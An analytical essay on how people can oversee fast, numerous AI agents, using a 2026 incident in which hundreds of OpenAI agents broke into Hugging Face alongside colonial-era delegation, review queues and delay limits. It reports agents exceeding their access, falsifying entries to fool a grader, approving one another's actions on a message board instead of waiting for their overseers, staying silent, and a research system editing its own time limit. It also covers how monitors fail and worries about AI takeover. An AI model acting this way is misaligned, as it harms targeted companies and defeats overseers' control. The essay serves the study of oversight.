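Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July. Counting each action as a decision and dividing the total by METR's estimate of 700 agents gives an R of about 25 per agent. This R is also an estimate, and the 17,600 includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

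For weeks the public believed that one or two agents had carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). With that few agents, R would have been about 9,000 to 18,000. The number of outstanding decisions is 17,600 however many agents there were, and that total determined how much Hugging Face had to read. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through the log.

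The agents also did a great deal that Hugging Face could not see, such as writing to one another and working on their original tasks. METR did not publish a total, but it dated the agents' actions using about 139,000 that happened to show the time. That is more than 100 per transcript (the record of one agent's reasoning and actions), and it must be only a fraction of the total. The table's last two rows instead use a rate of one decision every 80 seconds, the pace estimated earlier for Anthropic's agents.

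| What counts as a decision | R for one agent | Outstanding decisions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key events at Hugging Face, from entry to lock-out | far below 1 | 20 | OpenAI's own selection |
| Actions that Hugging Face recovered | about 25 | about 17,600 | count, divided by an estimate |
| All decisions from entry until many agents stopped on 12 July | about 940 | about 660,000 | estimate |
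| All decisions, had every agent run until OpenAI acted | about 9,200 | about 6.5 million | hypothetical |

The 660,000 figure is based on the assumption that all 700 agents worked on the attack for the full 21 hours. They joined at different times, so the figure is probably too high unless they worked much faster than Anthropic's agents. They may have, because nobody made them wait for approval.

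The agents together took 20 consequential steps in about 44 hours by OpenAI's count of key events, or about one every two hours. A person could have kept up with that pace if someone had picked those steps out of the rest. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed and led nowhere, so an overseer would have had to find the 20 important steps among thousands of others. OpenAI chose its list afterwards, when it knew which steps had mattered.

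### No agent warned a person

METR used an AI model to search all of its transcripts, about 1,300, for agents that tried to warn people or thought about it. METR found between three and six that considered a warning and none that gave one. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task. Others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one. One agent that found a private key in the logs called for urgent containment, but addressed this to the other agents.

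Some agents objected to the attack. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website about the case, counts at least twenty transcripts in which an agent asked itself whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking in and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." It then let them continue. Harry Verelst did much the same over the nawab's presents in 1765, and the directors in London heard nothing.

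The Spanish and Dutch overseers learned a good deal from subordinates who wrote home separately, such as the judges in Mexico and Barentsz in Surat. In principle, OpenAI had 1,200 possible informants. If each had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the odds against all of them staying silent would have been about 170,000 to one. Either the chance was far below 1%, or the agents' choices were not independent. The second is very likely, because nearly all of them were copies of one model and they were reading one another's messages. Overseers may therefore learn little more from a thousand copies than from one.

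An overseer in this position cannot take silence as a sign that all is well. Nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI gave these agents a channel for reporting misconduct or asked them to use one, so the incident did not test whether agents would report if they had an obvious way to do so.

The written record was also less reliable than it looked, because agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The falsified entries that METR found were small trials meant to deceive the marking program. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, which suggests that a person reading the transcripts would have seen what was going on.

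### What the investigators could check

OpenAI set the period that METR investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first notes in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, how well the company investigated, or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, is therefore the main source on why nobody stopped the agents sooner.

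Within that scope, the records were fairly complete. METR believes its transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and it traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. It estimated the times of most actions, and a few of those estimates may be off by hours.

The bigger weakness was that METR gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Most transcripts ran to many millions of tokens. Even at one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years, to get through 1,300 of them. METR spent roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI on the work. The copies made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. METR could not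 rule out that the copies had lied. It was concerned that their summaries might make the agents look more benign or better organised than they were, and thought the copies had probably skewed its impressions in other ways that are hard to predict.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. The researchers acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

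### Delay, inattention or cooperation

Delay was the main failure only at Hugging Face. The company noticed the intrusion quickly but took about two days, starting on a Saturday, to shut the agents out. The agents gained administrator access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after they first ran a command on the company's systems. A faster response would have limited the damage.

The main problem at OpenAI was that nobody was watching the agents. The company had AI monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but the estimate is probably optimistic because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it knew about this incident.

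More monitoring might not have prevented the break-in. On 27 June, two weeks earlier, responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the test could go on. Like the Colonial Office with Frere's ultimatum, they had the key evidence but did not see what it meant. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Requiring staff to justify continuing would have mattered more on 27 June than a faster alarm. If the alert also takes 30 minutes, T is about an hour and R about 45.

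The attack grew so large because the agents cooperated. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds dropped other work to join in, and over 90% of the 533 that METR tracked through that period took part. Agents handed their notes to successors, assigned one another jobs, and sometimes ruined their own chances on a task to get information for the others. METR thinks they achieved some results together that even a long-running agent could not have achieved alone.

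The break-in may not have needed hundreds of agents. A single agent found both the login details and the first way in. Ten of the 20 key events at Hugging Face came after the mass stoppage of 12 July, which left far fewer agents, though they could still use what the larger group had collected. METR found it hard to judge how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

Cooperation did more harm to oversight by giving the agents another place to seek approval. One agent recognised that it had no authority to harm a real company's systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had permission. In a different case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Agents got answers on the message board within minutes, while OpenAI took days to respond. Adams warned that a company that gives distant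 agents power may create a rival principal. The message board became one, although OpenAI had given it no power.

The formula for outstanding decisions, N × R, does not account for this because it treats the agents as separate. It also assumes that stopping an agent ends its influence. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping every agent on 13 July would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed that material.

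## Whether a larger ratio changes the problem in kind or in degree

Nobody counted most of the decisions in these cases, so the table uses assumed rates of one reportable decision a month for officials and one every 80 seconds for AI agents, except where a cell gives another basis.

| Case | T | d | N | R | N × R | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viceroy in Mexico, 1540s | 12 to 24 months | 1 month | 1 | 12 to 24 | 12 to 24 | unknown |
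| Governor in Manila, 1560s | 3 to 5 years | 1 month | 1 | 36 to 60 | 36 to 60 | unknown |
| Dutch governor-general in Batavia | 16 to 26 months | 1 month | 1 | 16 to 26 | 16 to 26 | patchy |
| English council at Calcutta, 1765 | 18 months | 1 month, or 4 to 10 days by committee meetings | 1 | 18, or 50 to 130 | same as R | most letters, none of the gifts |
| Lytton in India, 1878 | 12 hours to 1 week | 3.5 weeks | 1 | 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.02 to 0.3 | high |
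| Frere in South Africa, 1878 | 30 to 42 days | 1 month | 1 | about 1 | about 1 | high, but staff missed the key sentence |
| Knight Capital's router, 2012 | 45 minutes | 0.7 milliseconds | 1 | 4 million | 4 million | none by people |
| Anthropic's agents, August 2026, with an hourly check | 1 hour | 80 seconds | 30,000 | 45 | 1.35 million | most by machines, probably under 0.01% by people |
| Agents at Hugging Face, until the lock-out | 58 hours | about 2.3 hours, recovered actions only | 700 | 25 | 17,600 | none until Hugging Face's alert |
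| The same agents, had all run until OpenAI acted | 205 hours | 80 seconds | 700 | 9,200 | 6.5 million | none until OpenAI's alert |

The harm does not rise with the speed ratio, R. Lytton had the lowest ratio and still started a war, while the router had the highest and lost $460 million but caused no deaths.

An Anthropic agent that is checked hourly has a ratio of 45. This is within the range for Manila and below the Calcutta council's ratio when committee meetings count as decisions, even though the agent makes decisions more than 30,000 times as often as an official who makes one reportable decision a month. Anthropic's overseers have a harder job than the directors in London mainly because there are 30,000 agents to oversee.

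Counting only consequential decisions narrows the range of ratios. Núñez Vela made three before an answer could reach him, Clive and the council in Bengal made about four, and Knight's staff made two. The agents at Hugging Face took 20 key steps. If 0.8% of the decisions by Anthropic's agents are irreversible, one agent makes such a decision about every three hours, so R under an hourly check is about 0.4. But 30,000 agents together would make about 10,800 irreversible decisions before each check.

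### When reading falls behind

An overseer who wants to read everything has to read as fast as the agents produce it. Let h be the time a person needs to read one decision, and V the number of people reading at any moment. The load on them is

load = (N × h) / (d × V)

If decisions keep arriving faster than overseers can read them, so that the load stays above 1, the unread pile grows without limit. If the load stays below 1, the pile may grow during a busy spell but then shrinks. If Anthropic's entire staff of 3,500 read its agents' decisions for eight hours a day, at ten seconds each, about 1,170 of them would be reading at any moment, and the load would be 3.2. Each month would add about 690 million unread decisions, which would take the whole staff more than two months to read. If they read decisions in the order they arrived, then after about eight months a new decision would wait 18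 months for a reader, as long as Calcutta waited for an answer from London.

The overseer can keep the backlog small by leaving some output unread. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, finds that if output grows at a steady compound rate and reviewing capacity does not, the backlog stays bounded only if the share accepted for review falls towards zero at the same rate. If Anthropic's agents multiplied sixfold in five months, the share its staff could read would halve about every two months, from 31% in August to about 5% in January.

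Waits become long well before the load reaches 1. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from the theory of queues to people who check AI output:

average wait = load / (1 − load) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average reading time

Here c is the standard deviation of reading times divided by their average. If c is 1 and decisions take an average of ten seconds to read, the mean wait is ten seconds at a load of 0.5, 90 seconds at 0.9 and more than 16 minutes at 0.99.

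Faults that escape review create extra work later. Suppose a reviewer spends ten seconds on each decision, one decision in a hundred still contains a fault after review, and each such fault takes an hour to repair. The average decision then takes 46 seconds of human time, more than four times the reading time alone. The occasional long repairs also make decisions wait about 60 times as long as they would at the same load if each took exactly 46 seconds.

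Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a sensible reviewer checks less as the queue grows. Time spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so the reviewer lets more drafts through unread and spends less time on the ones they do read. Their ideal reviewer never gets tired, so overload lowers scrutiny even without approval fatigue.

The change at a load of 1 is sudden, but it is still a difference of degree, because hiring more readers raises the amount of work they can handle before reaching it. If Anthropic had six times as many agents, it would need about 67,000 people reading full time. No company would pay for that many readers, but the method would still work if one did.

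### When the answer comes late

A delayed correction can fail even if the overseer reads every report. Suppose an error of size y grows at rate a when nobody interferes, and the overseer answers each report with a correction k times the reported size. By the time the correction takes effect, the report is T old:

rate of change of y = a × y(now) − k × y(T ago)

If the correction strength k is smaller than the error's growth rate a, the error outgrows the correction. If k is large, a correction based on an old report can overshoot and create an error in the opposite direction, because earlier corrections may already have shrunk the original error. The next correction overshoots back, and the swings get larger.

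Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, use this equation as an example and work out the longest delay that each strength of correction can tolerate:

longest delay = arccos(a / k) / √(k² − a²)

When k is 1.1 times a, the limit is 0.94/a. It falls to 0.60/a when k is twice a, and to 0.28/a when k is five times a. Weaker corrections tolerate longer delays, but the limit never reaches 1/a. Proportional correction can therefore work only if

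a × T < 1

An error that grows at rate a doubles every 0.69/a. If the delay T is 18 months, even the most forceful orders from London cannot control errors that double in less than about 12.5 months.

| Overseer | T | Shortest doubling time that correction can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Directors in London, writing to Calcutta | 18 months | 12.5 months |
| Colonial Office, telegraphing Frere | 30 to 42 days | 21 to 29 days |
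| Hugging Face, during the attack | 58 hours | 40 hours |
| Someone checking an AI agent every hour | 1 hour | 42 minutes |

*Improved control of delayed measured systems* gives a step-by-step version of the rule, in which the error must grow by a factor of less than 1 + 1/t per step if the answer comes t steps late. If each decision is a step, t is the speed ratio, R. The error can then grow by at most 2.2% per decision at an R of 45, and by at most 0.18% at the illustrative governor's R of 550. Over a whole review cycle, both limits allow the error to grow about 2.7-fold.

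Speed therefore matters only through a × T. A faster agent is harder to correct only if its errors grow faster. An AI agent that copies a mistaken assumption into every file it writes spreads the mistake faster when it writes faster. But when a governor makes decisions twice as often, colonists' anger doesn't necessarily grow twice as fast, because it also depends on harvests, rumours and the arrival of ships.

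The Hugging Face agents give a rough idea of how fast trouble can grow among software agents. Within three hours of the first message on their main board, 53 agents had posted there. If the number grew exponentially from one, it doubled about every half hour, and T would have had to be under 45 minutes to steer the group. Under OpenAI's new procedure, T may be about an hour, which is slightly too long to steer a group growing that fast. It would be short enough to shut the group down while it was still small, because stopping an agent doesn't require a correction in proportion to the error.

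The limit also applies only to errors that compound. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, prove that systems that accumulate errors without compounding them can tolerate any delay if the correction is gentle enough. Knight's unwanted position was closer to this type. The firm could have controlled it at any delay, but the losses mounted the whole time.

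An overseer who can predict the agent can get around the limit. Kunisch and Rodrigues correct for the error they expect to find when the correction arrives. To calculate it, they take the error in the latest report, grow it forward by T and add the effect of corrections already on their way. The Dutch directors did something similar when they used Barentsz's letters to forbid a blockade of Surat ten months before Batavia ordered it. Their prediction was good, but Van der Lijn disobeyed them.

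Prediction also magnifies mistakes in the report. If an error doubles every six months and the answer takes 18 months, the overseer has to multiply the reported size by eight, which also multiplies any inaccuracy in it by eight. Knowing how long the answer will take also helps. Middleton and Miller show that when the delay is uncertain, any fixed linear rule for correcting an error that keeps multiplying has a maximum delay it can tolerate. Rules that vary over time can be designed to avoid this limit.

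This threshold comes closer to a difference in kind than the reading queue does, because past it, putting more effort into stronger orders makes matters worse. A shorter *T* would make the method work again, but in 1765 no amount of money could have brought an answer from Calcutta in a month. The equation is a simplification, though, since real overseers rarely correct in exact proportion. Nobody has measured *a* for a colony or a group of AI agents, either.

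### Methods that still work at high ratios

The sample size an overseer needs depends little on the total number of decisions. An overseer who checks 3,000 random decisions and finds nothing wrong can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 are bad, whether the total is a million or a billion. Anthropic's monitor blocks one decision in 47,000. To show with the same confidence that bad decisions are rarer than that among the ones it allows, reviewers would have to check a random sample of about 141,000 and find nothing wrong. At ten seconds each, that would take about 390 hours, or roughly ten weeks' work for one person.

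Sampling is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If people check 0.01% of decisions, they have a 63% chance of catching a fault that occurs 10,000 times, but only a one in 10,000 chance of catching a single disastrous act. They also have to recognise a fault when they see it, and the Colonial Office failed to recognise the one in Frere's sentence about an ultimatum.

Standing instructions and automatic limits work at any R because the agent never waits for an answer. A working cap on Knight's total position would have held at any order rate. But an automatic limit works only if a machine can measure what is being limited and the agent cannot change the limit. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend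 the limit.

Slow information can improve an agent's incentives. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, study partners who see only imperfect signs of each other's conduct. If the partners care enough about the future, reporting those signs sooner reduces the scope for cooperation.

In a simplified example, a manager receives one sign a month about a distant employee. An honest employee produces a bad sign in 10% of months and a dishonest one in 30%. If the manager punishes every bad sign, the honest employee is punished more than once a year on average, and the dishonest one only three times as often. If the manager instead waits until the end of the year and punishes only when there were three or more bad signs, the honest employee is punished in 11% of years and the dishonest one in 75%, almost seven times as often. The residencia, the Spanish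 inquiry at the end of an official's term, similarly judged years of conduct at once.

The gain is in deterrence, but the manager leaves any damage uncorrected for a year. The argument also assumes that the agent cares about later punishment and cannot track the running tally. Van der Lijn, who went home rich, did not meet the first condition.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* makes a related case against reviewing too much. It treats a reviewer's attention as a budget that every request draws on. In its simulation, a guard decides which of 125 actions by a coding agent to send to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%.

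| Requests the reviewer can handle while fresh | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything was worse than sending about two thirds. The paper acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue it assumes, and it did not test any people. The absolute figures are high partly because many of the 125 actions are deliberately hard.

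An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, when a guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100. Sending more actions for review therefore weakens oversight, but a second fresh reviewer would help, so this too is a difference of degree.

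### Failures that more effort does not fix

A person cannot approve each act if judging it takes longer than the act can wait. In the crash of May 2010, prices moved faster than anyone could judge an order, however many reviewers there were. A coding agent's work can usually wait, so with enough reviewers, people could in principle approve its every action. The speed ratio R doesn't measure whether an act can wait long enough to be judged.

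Later review has a similar limit, because it prevents harm only if the harm takes longer than T. Officials in Bengal abandoned Ramnarayan, and the nawab put him to death, about a year before London could have answered a question about him. Lytton's mission to Kabul shows that harm can come before review even at a low ratio. Faster agents do harm in less time. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrator access in less than 13 hours.

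In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) worries that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells this technology, and he does not show how he arrived at the timing. If he is right about the scale, though, only preventive checks would help.

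Copies can also fail together. Suppose each of 30,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, about three agents will have one, and an overseer can deal with them one by one. If the agents are identical copies, there is a one in 10,000 chance that all of them have the flaw, and otherwise none does. The expected number of flawed agents is the same, but an overseer who can handle three may be unable to handle 30,000. In 1544 the emperor's two agents responded differently to the same order, so he lost control of Peru but kept Mexico. If both had been copies of Núñez Vela, he might have lost Mexico too. A shared flaw is easier to find by sampling, since any copy can reveal it, and a developer can fix every copy at once, but someone has to find the flaw before the copies act on it.

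The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that the traditional ways of controlling agents may not work on AI. Kolt thinks that economics and the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, describe the problems of AI agents well, but that scholars and courts developed the solutions for human beings.

Monitoring becomes expensive when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and some of their work, such as business decisions for an online shop, is hard to judge at any speed. Close human supervision also defeats much of the purpose of using agents. When monitoring finds a problem, the usual penalties may not work, because an AI system doesn't necessarily care about money, prison or reputation. Programming it to care about them would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Shutting an agent down may be costly, and some agents might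 resist it.

Only part of this depends on the speed ratio. Monitoring takes more work as the number of decisions rises, but a fine would be useless against an AI agent at any speed. Adams found that the Dutch company's threats lost their force when its servants could turn to the English, even though the distance had not changed. AI agents are also easier to oversee than colonial governors in some respects. Kolt notes that they can keep detailed records automatically, that developers can read their intermediate reasoning, and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people.

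### Machines that watch machines

An automated monitor reads at the agents' speed, so it reduces both T and the load on human readers. Kolt considers this approach promising but potentially dangerous. A monitor is exposed to the same risks as the agents it watches, and if people come to rely on it, its failure could do wide and lasting damage.

The benefit of a monitor depends on it failing independently of the agent. If an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 decisions and an independent monitor misses one harmful decision in 100, harm gets through once in 100,000 decisions. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and shares its blind spots, it may miss nearly every harmful decision, leaving the rate near one in 1,000. METR's investigators saw a sign of this when copies of GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the point of view of the agents whose records they were reading. The Dutch East India Company's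 government in Batavia had a related weakness, since it answered the trading posts faster than the directors could but developed interests of its own.

Somebody therefore has to oversee the monitor. People can do this because it is a much smaller job than overseeing the agents. Seven people could investigate everything that Anthropic's monitor blocked in August, and others could check a random sample of what it let through. They could also add known faults to what the monitor reviews and count how many it catches, much as Reid and colleagues suggest for human reviewers. If it caught 950 of 1,000, it would miss about 5% of faults of that type.

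But people can plant only faults they have thought of, and can count only the misses they recognise. If an agent's work is too complex for them to judge, they learn little from checking a sample, and adding a second monitor to check the first does not solve this. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a stronger model fools the weaker model that monitors it. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last. One such property may be the readable reasoning in which the Hugging Face agents discussed their plans.

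### Fewer agents, or agents that wait

A company could also decide how much it can review and run only as many agents as that allows. Setting the load to 1 gives the largest number:

N = V × d / h

Suppose Anthropic assigned 35 people, 1% of its staff, to read agents' decisions for eight hours a day. At ten seconds per decision, they could keep up with about 90 agents, compared with the 30,000 Anthropic ran in August. If they read only the irreversible decisions, at a minute each, they could cover about 1,900 agents. This assumes that 0.8% of decisions are irreversible and that someone can identify them in advance.

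The company could reach the same load by making agents wait. Reid and colleagues describe slowing or pausing agents when reviewers have too much to do, and *Flow-by-Flow* lets through only as much output as reviewers can handle. Waiting already has this effect, because agents directed by Anthropic staff spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person.

An obvious objection to a limit of 1,900 agents is that it would end most of the work that the other 28,000 do, and a company that accepted it could lose ground to a competitor that did not. A limit on numbers also gives companies a reason to run each agent faster or for longer, which raises R. The nine agents in Anthropic's safety project would have had a ratio of about 4,000 if nobody had intervened. A small number of agents can also do serious harm, as at Hugging Face, where a single agent found the first way in.

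Limits help most where reviewers are the bottleneck. They would not have helped the directors in London, who had only one council in Calcutta to answer and were delayed by the time ships took to carry letters.

### Slower development

Slower development would limit how fast agents' numbers and speed grow and give people longer to build better ways to oversee them, but it would not reduce the ratio for agents already at work. If output grows sixfold every five months, the share that a fixed staff can review halves about every two months. At half that growth rate, the share halves about every four months.

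Support for the idea grew in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The Hugging Face break-in added to the pressure. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, another process that grows faster than anyone can correct it.

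In September Amodei called for companies to improve AI models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that the agents at Hugging Face had acted together against targets nobody had told them to attack. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it making models safer.

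Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation that included speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

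The outside evaluators could shorten T inside a company by noticing and reporting incidents there, but only if their reports led to action. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' behaviour at least three times before the break-in, and the test continued.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the plan leaves the industry to regulate itself in ways that favour Anthropic. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. The plan compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but governments require those supervisors. Evaluators who earned much less than the staff beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earned similar salaries, the money would come from Anthropic's own backers. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's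 audits of Enron before Enron collapsed.

Amodei did call on governments to make other companies match the first step, and the November proposal, which came after Karpf's article, is for legislation. That answers part of the objection, but it does not show that evaluators would be independent, and a law modelled on Anthropic's existing practices would still cost its rivals more than it cost Anthropic. Karpf also wants regulators to use their existing powers, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive.

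Companies also face the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline. Each might be safer if all of them slowed down, but each gains by carrying on while the others slow. A binding rule could solve this within one country. A rule between countries would also require a way to verify compliance, which Amodei acknowledges is difficult.

Governments have a long review cycle. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and some of the rules for high-risk systems will not take effect until December 2027, more than six and a half years later. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act treats AI systems as fairly stable products and that occasional checks don't equip regulators to oversee agents or intervene in what they do. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*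 who takes a day to say hello to another tree. If AI capabilities keep growing at their recent pace, a law that takes six years to take effect would come many model generations after the one that prompted it. Slower development would shorten that gap only if companies kept to the slower pace while legislators worked.
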